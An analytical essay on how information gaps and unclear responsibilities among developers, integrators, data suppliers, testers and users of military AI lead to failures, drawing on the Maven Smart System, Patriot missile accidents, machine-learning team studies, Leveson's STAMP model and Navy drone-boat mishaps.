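# Communication and coordination failures between the organisations that build and use military AI

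## Developers, integrators and users of military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, find and rank possible targets, plan strikes, keep track of supplies and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. A single organisation rarely makes such a system alone. A software company writes the platform, an AI laboratory supplies a model that runs inside it, an intelligence agency provides the data, and a headquarters on another continent acts on the output. Each has information that the others need. The laboratory knows what sort of input its model handles badly, and the agency knows, or can find out, how old its data are. Sometimes they do not pass this information on, and sometimes each organisation does its own part acceptably but the parts do not work together. The outcome can be unsafe or unlawful, and it may then be hard to tell who should be held responsible.

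Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, sort the people around a military AI system by what they do. Developers, who are mostly software engineers, data scientists and similar specialists, create the AI. Users work with the finished product, and include political leaders, commanders and their advisers on law, strategy and intelligence. Integrators work between the two groups, fitting the AI into the technology, routines and chains of decision that a government or military already has. An integrator may be a project manager, a systems engineer, a human-factors expert or a lawyer. Job titles are a poor guide to these roles, since one lawyer may check that the AI is developed legally, and the same lawyer or another may later check that it is used legally. A few very experienced people belong to all three groups.

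The paper focuses on integrators, whom most writing on the subject overlooks. Developers tend to know little about military operations, and users tend to know little about software, so someone has to tell developers what the system is for and teach users what its display means. Müller and colleagues give an example of what can happen when nobody does this work. In 2025 senior US officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on Signal, a consumer messaging app, and accidentally added a journalist to the group because one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. The encryption held, but there was no check that a number belonged to the person named beside it. A trained integrator would probably have asked for one. Integrators also have little power over users, who may outrank them, overrule them or, if the integrators are outside consultants, dismiss them.

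Their paper concerns the resort to force, meaning the decision whether to go to war, and some of it does not apply to the conduct of a war. AI that informs a decision to go to war has a few very powerful users and few precedents to train on, and no one can later establish what would have happened otherwise. AI for targeting has thousands of users and is used many times a day, and some targeting errors become visible within hours. The division into three functions is still useful because all three exist in both settings.

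It is also incomplete, as the authors allow when they write of "at least three" groups. Four other parties matter enough to stand apart:

- **Data suppliers**, often intelligence agencies, provide the records and imagery that the software works on. Sound software with a stale record in it still gives a wrong answer.
- **Procurement offices** write the contracts, and so settle much of what a supplier has to disclose and to whom.
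- **Testers** establish the system's operating limits, the conditions under which it works as designed.
- **Legal reviewers** judge whether a new weapon is lawful at all (the weapons review) or whether a particular strike is.

Müller and colleagues mention intelligence services and testing, and they count lawyers among the integrators and legal advisers among the users. But they do not treat any of these as a group with its own knowledge and interests.

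### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System involves all of these parties. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with computer vision. Google worked on the early version but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from employees who did not want to help the Pentagon, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. By 28 February 2026, when the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, the software did much more than analyse video.

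*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven's role in the war. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It listed targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and ranked them by importance. For a given target, it proposed the unit best placed to strike, the direction of attack and the munition. After a strike, it took in the damage reports and produced a new list, all within minutes. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some of these may not have started as Maven suggestions, but the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits the system with helping to reach that number.

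US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out who supplied the parts. The Defense Intelligence Agency provided target data, apparently including the outdated entry behind the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Palantir made the platform. The AI company Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude, which was added to the system in late 2024.

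Claude's contribution is less certain. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helped the other modules work together and gave operators a simpler way to query them, and says it did not itself recommend targets. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. Klare, by contrast, attributes the ability to generate and rank target lists to the system that resulted from adding Claude. Both accounts could be right if Claude passed on requests for lists that other components then compiled, but neither gives enough technical detail to tell.

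People still stood between the software and the strike. Defense One, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, lays out the sequence:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to the available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes.
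5. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. An operations staff issues orders to the units that fly the missions.

Maven compresses some of these steps. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

Maven's integrator is harder to identify. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps calls the system government-owned and contractor-operated, a commercial platform holding data that belongs to the Defense Department. Palantir therefore does a good part of the integration. But the Marines also have two teams, Task Force Maven and Project Dynamis, to bring the system into service, and each command has to name someone to lead the work locally. Stanley has added that operational units rebuild the process they receive to suit themselves. So some of Maven's users are also integrators, and when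 a headquarters changes its routine, the engineers who designed the tool around the old one may not know.

Responsibility for procurement and approval has also moved between offices. The Army's research laboratory signed a five-year contract with Palantir in 2024 worth up to nearly $100 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported another five-year contract that May, to open Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run US operations. Until this year the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, administered Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered its transfer to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. His memo also gave the department's research and engineering office the role of authorizing official,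 the person who formally accepts the risk of running a system on military networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The memo contained almost two dozen such directions, due by the end of September. The handover took place during the war in which the system was being used most heavily.

Feinberg's order also requires the Palantir-made Maven system to become a program of record, which would give it stable, long-term funding. The imagery agency's own Maven work, on geospatial AI, had held that status since November 2023 (Defense Daily, *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*, 2023). When Harper (2026) wrote about the order on 22 September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, the change had not yet been made and the deadline was eight days away.

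Maven, meanwhile, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper, so at least half of the September users had under nine months' experience with it. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every combatant command was using it by March. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

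Maven no longer uses Claude, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the model's use and the department moved to other suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael says in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that the Maven work had switched "months ago" and that its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. But the BBC's sources, cited in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), say Claude remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. Michael had said that about a tenth of the department's classified AI work had still to move, so the sources may have had other systems in mind. If they meant Maven, a senior official and people close to the work disagree about which company's model a targeting system was using in wartime.

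### Two kinds of failure

With this many parties, both communication and coordination can fail. Communication fails when one party has information that another needs, but the other never receives it or does not understand it. Suppose a developer discovers that its image detector mistakes water tankers for fuel tankers in low light, and notes this in a test report. Communication has failed if the analysts who rely on the detector never see the report, or if they see it but cannot tell from the statistics that the finding applies to them.

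In a coordination failure, the parties' actions do not fit together, or each party leaves a necessary task to another. Suppose a supplier replaces the language model inside a targeting platform. The supplier expects the command to test the new model on the command's own tasks before relying on it. The command assumes that the test office's approval of the old model covers the new one, and the test office is waiting for somebody to ask. Nobody tests the new model because the three have not agreed whose job that is. More information would not necessarily help, since all three may already know that the model has changed.

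Other things go wrong with military systems that belong under neither heading:

- **A faulty component:** a drone's camera burns out in flight and the drone loses its target.
- **Deliberate misuse:** an officer who knows that a building is a hospital enters it in the database as a barracks so that aircraft will bomb it.
- **A bad decision made with full information:** a commander reads and understands an accurate estimate of the civilians in a building, and orders a strike that kills far too many of them for what it gains.

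Whether a failure counts as a communication failure depends on who knew what. If the camera's maker had known of the defect and told nobody who flew the drone, the first case would be a communication failure as well. A historical example in Müller and colleagues shows how hard this can be to judge from a distance. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration and think that better training of the users might have prevented the mistake. That diagnosis fits if the signallers did not know that reusing codewords was dangerous, but if they knew and were careless, it was a different kind of mistake and more training would have helped less.

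### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the law

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets or actions for a human to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone has worked this way since the 1990s, with software far simpler than Maven's. It circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the source.

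The difference between decision support and autonomous weapons affects when information has to arrive. With decision support, a warning about a target can in principle still reach the person who approves the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to learn what the developers and testers know about its limits before activating it, because afterwards there may be no one in a position to use that information. In practice this difference can shrink. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval could become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests.

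International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with either kind of system. It governs how the parties to a conflict fight, whatever their reasons, while the United Nations Charter governs whether a state may go to war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the three rules most directly relevant to targeting. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three rules as binding.

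- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
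- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

"Feasible" here means practicable in the circumstances of the time. For a planner at Central Command, those circumstances include the information that the agencies and companies behind the software have passed on, and the time it would take to ask them for the rest.

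## When designers and users work from different assumptions

A supplier can hand over every document it has and still leave out something the user needs, because the system's designers never thought to write it down. They may have assumed that the crew would switch the equipment off every few hours, or that friendly aircraft would always answer a radio challenge. An unstated assumption about use is a condition that the system needs to work properly, that the designers count on, and that nobody has told the users about. It is often an unwritten operating limit.

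An unstated assumption is different from a software bug or poor training. A bug is a mistake in the code that makes a program do what its programmers did not intend, but a program with no bugs can still depend on an unstated assumption. When training is poor, the organisation knows what its operators should do but has failed to teach them. An unstated assumption can remain after programmers fix the bugs and instructors improve the training, because neither group knows that anything is missing.

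*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, points out that investigators often count software as having failed only if the code did not meet its written requirements. They can then clear the software and blame the crew, even if the requirements were wrong about how crews would use it.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot air defence units in the area, was protecting the air base but did not fire. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government, to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way Patriot's computer kept time.

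The Army first wanted Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected the batteries to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, they generally stayed in permanent positions, waiting for Scuds that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

To follow a missile, Patriot's computer predicts where it will be next and processes radar echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining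 digits and the result was slightly low.

GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tick of the clock. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so after *T* hours the computed time is wrong by about

36,000 × *T* × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.00343 × *T* seconds.

The range gate is then misplaced by that error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of roughly 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,700 metres per second) that it gives elsewhere for a Scud.

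| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot stopped tracking a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. The shift was 20 per cent after eight hours and grew steadily, so it reached 50 per cent after about 20 hours. If these percentages are shares of the gate's width, the gate was about 275 metres wide, and after 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times that width.

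The first evidence came from Israel, where commanders used portable data recorders with their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too but did not connect them, because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

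Officials in Huntsville thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They confirmed the loss of accuracy, and on 16 February they released new software that corrected for it. But they did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking altogether, although the calculation is simple (8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours).

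On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that a software change was coming. It did not specify how long a run would cause the problem. Army officials told GAO they had assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February, so it was last restarted on about the day of the warning or earlier. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February.

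Army officials attributed the ten days between the upgrade's release and its arrival to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* also says the upgrade had low priority because technical specialists discounted the possibility of long runs. GAO's account confirms that the specialists discounted this possibility, but not that doing so delayed the shipment.

An instruction to restart the system at least every eight hours was the only message that could have made the difference by itself. The project office could have written it on 11 February. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, and crews could have done it without understanding range gates. Getting the new software a day sooner would also have helped, but somebody had to fly it in, and installing it meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours. A message from the field telling Huntsville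 that crews left the system on for days would have exposed the mistaken assumption, but someone would still have had to act on it.

The instruction would have let Alpha Battery track the Scud and given it a chance to fire, but the missile might still have got through. Patriot's record in that war is disputed, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) cites 1992 congressional testimony that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates.

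The rounding error was a bug, but it did little harm on the short runs the designers had in mind. Better training would not have helped, because nobody had yet calculated how long the system could safely run.

### Friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Engineers and testers had known for years that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

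Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that an aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board. US Central Command's inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

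*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. In several, one party had taken something for granted about another. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The navigator had checked his IFF switches, but the set had most likely lost power without the cockpit showing it. The crew thought it was working, so they had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the Patriots' positions. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that might have identified the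 Tornado.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile because it followed the rule its programmers had given it. That rule suited a sky full of enemy missiles, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reported nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate chosen for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" it identified would be friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles through the same air traffic, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. The same error rate is therefore tolerable in one war and dangerous in another, and the crew cannot tell from the display which kind of war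 they are in.

The designers' assumptions about Patriot date back to the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the early studies of the system. One of the main contractor's engineers told him that the logic for its automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no aircraft to confuse with them. The early studies found the logic too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, for use against conventional air threats. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control and the Army was pleased with the system's performance. In 1992 Hawley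 wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but he did not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests showed Patriot's automated logic misclassifying tracks. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

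Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that their training covered generic threats but neglected the threats specific to Iraq and the identification of false alarms. According to Hawley, operator training and standing procedures did not include information about misclassification. He allows that some users may have been told about it and done nothing effective in response.

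Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, describes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how its display showed missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as incoming missiles. In an account in The Register (2004), a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in to tell a crew not to shoot. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a contractor's employee on site could recognise an error that the crew could not.

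Hawley attributes the gap partly to administrative rules. When an Army test revealed a problem with hardware or software, the programme manager had to produce a plan for correcting it, and an independent evaluator followed its progress. When a 2006 test of new Patriot software revealed a problem with training, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Developers also tended to dismiss operators' mistakes in tests as training problems that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the system's classification errors but never tested whether they could, and operators would have had little time to do so. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds.

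The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. Commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered their launchers to standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a false ballistic missile track to appear on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that he meant only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and an interceptor flew towards the false track. Its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 there, and the pilot was killed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thinks unfair.

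The Army's inquiry also blamed training, and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. That criticism is fair, but the people who wrote the courses could not teach crews about faults they had not heard of. Poor communication was also only part of the problem. Hawley's 1992 warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they kept using automatic mode. Crews have since learned to question the system's classifications, and more people oversee the decision to fire. But similar mistakes still happened in tests of later software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

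*Machine Failing* explains such failures by the way the Pentagon has usually bought software. Work follows a fixed sequence (requirements, design, development, testing, deployment), and operators give their views near the end, when changing the design costs too much. The paper contrasts this explanation with two older theories. "Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are bound to happen in very complex systems that leave little time to recover. Research on "high reliability organisations" credits good safety records to experienced crews and a culture of learning from mistakes. Neither fits Dhahran well, since the cause was simple and the crew had no way to know about it. Normal accidents theory better fits the false ballistic missile in the second shootdown. Such false tracks appeared when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, which a developer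 testing one battery could easily miss.

The paper's strongest support is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's captain routinely ran the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions, and this removed safeguards that the designers had built in. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors engineers about the design. When it asked crews for their views after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles to their touch screens.

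### Studies of machine-learning teams

The Patriot inquiries each dealt with one weapon. Two interview studies from around 2020 examined how often people who build software with machine learning run into wrong assumptions of this kind, and what those assumptions concern. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neither study was about weapons, but the first came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department.

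Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each between November 2019 and July 2020. They defined a "mismatch" as a problem that occurs when someone makes a wrong assumption about part of the system, and that sharing information would have prevented. Two researchers independently checked each transcript passage against this definition, and a third helped settle their disagreements. The interviews yielded 140 mismatches and 232 pieces of information that somebody had not communicated.

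Of the 232 items of missing information, about 36 per cent concerned the trained model, which data scientists build and software engineers then fit into a larger system. Another 16 per cent concerned the computing environment in which the model would run, and 15 per cent the task it was for. The rest concerned data and development tools. Among the gaps to do with the trained model, the most common were test cases and technical specifications, at 17 per cent each, while the decisions, assumptions and limitations behind the model made up 14 per cent. These last gaps, together with missing facts about where data came from and what they contained, bear directly on the conditions in which a model works, and make up roughly a seventh of all the items.

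A follow-up survey asked 31 people, about half of whom had also given interviews, what information was important to share. All 16 data scientists named the measures used to evaluate a model, as did eight of the ten software engineers. All ten engineers and 15 of the 16 data scientists named the model's limitations and how to interpret its output. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the professions' different priorities contribute to the mismatches, but the differences are small, and nearly everyone rated nearly everything important. If people agree that information is important and still do not pass it on, something other than their priorities must be stopping them.

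One result recalls the unused data recorders of 1991. Twenty of the gaps about the computing environment, over half, concerned records of how the model was performing in use. A data scientist described hearing of a bad prediction in the field and being unable to reproduce it without the input that had caused it. Yet survey respondents marked these records as not important more often than any other item about the computing environment. The researchers attributed this to the lack of people who run systems day to day. They had asked their interviewees to help them find some, but most could not name anyone on their team who did that job.

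The study cannot be used to estimate what share of failures comes from poor communication, because the researchers left out every problem that sharing information would not have solved. They also interviewed people they already knew, mostly data scientists. But one observation is directly relevant to military buyers. Moving a model from one programming language to another is error-prone when the specifications are missing, and trouble with this seemed common mostly among interviewees from government, where outside contractors develop the models.

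*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. The researchers compared the interviews with 61 published papers and sent a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom replied and broadly agreed. In 13 of the organisations, a team built the model first and then worked out the product around it, while in another 13 the product came first. In both groups, the people building the model often had only a vague idea of what it was for. One said that his team did not know the model's intended domain and so could not decide which data to include.

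The requirements that model builders did receive rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Several builders saw a model do well on the data they had and then badly in use, because nobody had told them how the real data would differ. Documentation was almost never good enough for them to understand the data. One interviewee wished for a week or two with someone who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". Teams that owned a data source also changed it without warning the teams that relied on it.

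Nahar and colleagues interviewed no clients and few managers, and developers on government projects declined interviews more often than others did. One team they interviewed was building a health system for a government client and heard from the client only when something went wrong. It is impossible to tell from this sample how common such arrangements are in defence work.

Both studies predate the wide use of large language models, but documentation was still a problem in 2023. One practitioner in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) had one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, which left little engineering time to help the scientists. Scientists tended to write documents for other scientists, and the study recommends documents that every role can understand.

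### Operating limits of learned models

Patriot's limit in 1991 was a single number that anyone with the code could have worked out by hand. No one can work out from a learned model's code where the model stops being reliable. Such a model generally does well on inputs that resemble its training data and less well on others, but there is no agreed way to measure resemblance, and an image can differ from the training images in season, camera, angle, dust, terrain or something no one thought to list.

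An overall accuracy figure can hide a mismatch between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. A vehicle detector might be right on 98 per cent of images taken in clear daylight and 68 per cent of those taken at dusk. If nine tenths of the test images were taken in daylight, its overall accuracy would be 95 per cent (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68). The supplier could correctly report that figure, but a unit that flies half its missions at dusk would get 83 per cent. The tester could warn the unit by sorting the results by time of day, but would need to know when the unit flies to think of doing so.

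Once people have labelled the images, a tester can run thousands of them through a learned detector in an afternoon. Nobody could run that many trials that quickly with missiles and aircraft. But the detector's results cover only the conditions in the test set.

Lewis and colleagues proposed using software to detect some of these changes. Their example is a tool that uses a chi-square test to compare the training data with the data arriving in use. The tool sorts both into categories and calculates how many new items each category should contain if nothing had changed. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, then it adds up the results. If 1,000 new images should include 900 from daylight and 100 from dusk, but include 500 of each, the sum is 400² ÷ 900 + 400² ÷ 100, or about 1,780. Chance alone would produce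 a sum above 4 only about one time in twenty, so the tool raises an alarm.

The tool can flag differences in the images only for features that someone chose to record. If the trouble comes from a new kind of camouflage and the tool sorts images by time of day, it will miss it. With enough images, the tool will also flag differences far too small to affect the detector, and operators who get many such alarms may start to ignore them. Because the tool compares only inputs, it cannot show whether the detector's answers have become worse.

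Language models are even harder to describe in this way because users can type anything. Maven's users work on everything from targeting to budgeting, and no test can cover every kind of request they make. Users also have to learn each model's limits separately. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, operators who knew which kinds of question it handled badly could not assume that the new models failed on the same ones.

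## Hazards that appear when separately built parts are joined

A supplier can know the exact limits of its own part without knowing what will happen when somebody connects it to another supplier's part. NASA most probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 for this reason. The lander's software was designed to cut the engine when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could briefly produce a similar signal. Engineers knew this and meant the software to ignore it, but the requirements they gave the programmers did not describe the false signal. The programmers followed the requirements, and the software probably shut the engine down about 40 metres above the surface.

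A supplier guarantees some behaviour *G*, but only under assumptions *A* about what the part will receive from its surroundings. Like Patriot's designers, the supplier may not have written *A* down. When an integrator joins two parts, someone has to show that what each part delivers satisfies the other's assumptions, and that the two guarantees together rule out an accident. A supplier's own tests show only that its *G* follows from its *A*. They do not cover the other company's part, which the supplier may never have seen.

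Suppose a developer supplies a model that labels vehicles in drone footage and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The integrator sets a headquarters map to show only labels that score 0.8 or higher, because nine in ten of those were right in tests. The developer then releases a version that is better at telling vehicles apart but gives higher scores overall, so only six in ten of the labels on the map are now right. Checking each part for faults would not reveal the problem, because the model has improved, the integrator's filter works as specified, and the analysts are following their procedure.

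### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an accident model for problems of this sort in 2004. She called it STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and described it at length in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson starts from the conditions that keep a system safe, which she calls safety constraints, and asks who was supposed to enforce each one and why they did not. Investigators using older models look instead for a chain of events, and usually for the part or person that failed first.

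Take an operator on shore who steers an uncrewed boat by remote control:

1. The boat is the controlled process. One safety constraint is that it must not hit anybody.
2. The operator is the controller. She enforces the constraint through control actions, such as turning the boat or stopping its engine.
3. The boat's camera, radar and position signal give her feedback.
4. From the feedback and her training she forms a picture of the boat and its surroundings, which Leveson calls a process model. She chooses her actions by this picture, so if it is wrong, a sensible action can be dangerous.

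If video reaches a boat's remote operator three seconds late and the boat is moving at 10 metres a second, the boat is 30 metres ahead of where she sees it, so she may steer correctly for a position it has already left.

Software can be a controller too. Its process model is the values it stores about the thing it controls, such as "engine in neutral" or "nearest object 95 metres away". Leveson lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may omit a needed action; take an action that creates a hazard; take the right action too early, too late or out of order; or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

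A military AI system has many such loops, one above another, and they cross company and security boundaries. In the example of the vehicle-labelling model they might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it needs | Where the feedback can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, through training and updates | Wrong labels from real missions, with the images that caused them | The images are secret, or nobody keeps them |
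| Integrator | The assembled system, through settings, connections and procedures | Notice of changes to the model, and of how analysts really use the map | The developer updates the model without notice, or the unit changes its routine |
| Analysts in the unit | Patrols or strikes, through requests and recommendations | What was actually at the location, and how old and how certain each label is | The map uses one symbol for a confirmed vehicle and a guess, or patrols report to a different office |
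| Commander | The analysts' work, through orders and rules for using the map | How often the labels are wrong, and how long analysts spend checking them | Staff count the targets they process but not the mistakes |

Updates and orders travel down this structure because a contract or the chain of command requires them. Feedback mostly has to travel up, and there may be no contract that requires anyone to send it. The developer in the example could have prevented the 40 wrong labels by asking how the integrator used the scores, or the integrator could have done so by testing the new version against the old setting, but either would have needed a reason to think of it.

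To show that the method can find hazards before an accident, Leveson cites, among other evidence, an analysis of the American missile defence system, which joins radars, interceptors and command software of different ages and from different makers. By her account, the analysts found so many ways for an interceptor to launch inadvertently that testing and deployment were delayed six months while the problems were fixed. She invented the method, and no one can tell how many of those launches would have happened, but the analysis is a fair test of the idea because many of the parts had been in service before they were joined.

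STAMP does not estimate how likely an accident is, so it does little to help a programme manager choose which of two hundred hazards to fix first. It also depends on the analyst including every controller in the diagram, which is harder before an accident than after one, when everyone knows which feedback mattered.

### The Navy's drone boats

In 2025 the US Navy had several accidents with uncrewed boats whose hulls and autonomy software came from different companies. It was testing them for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones by that August. BlackSea Technologies built one 16-foot boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and the defence contractors L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software to drive it. Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, made another boat, the Corsair.

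On 23 June, support vessels were towing GARC boats out of a harbour in southern California with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), the autonomy mode then came on in a GARC running L3Harris's software. That mode required the boat to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It sped off while still tied to the towboat, swerved across the towboat's bow and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned back towards him. The captain of another towboat put his own vessel in between, and a third crew pulled the man out, without serious injury, three minutes after the trouble began.

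Keeping 80 metres from everything is a good rule in open water. If the towline was shorter than that, which seems likely in a harbour, the drone could not keep its distance without dragging the towboat along or breaking free. Manson gives no sign that the software could represent a towline, and nobody expected it to need to, since autonomy was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. The safety of the arrangement therefore depended on the lock that kept autonomy off.

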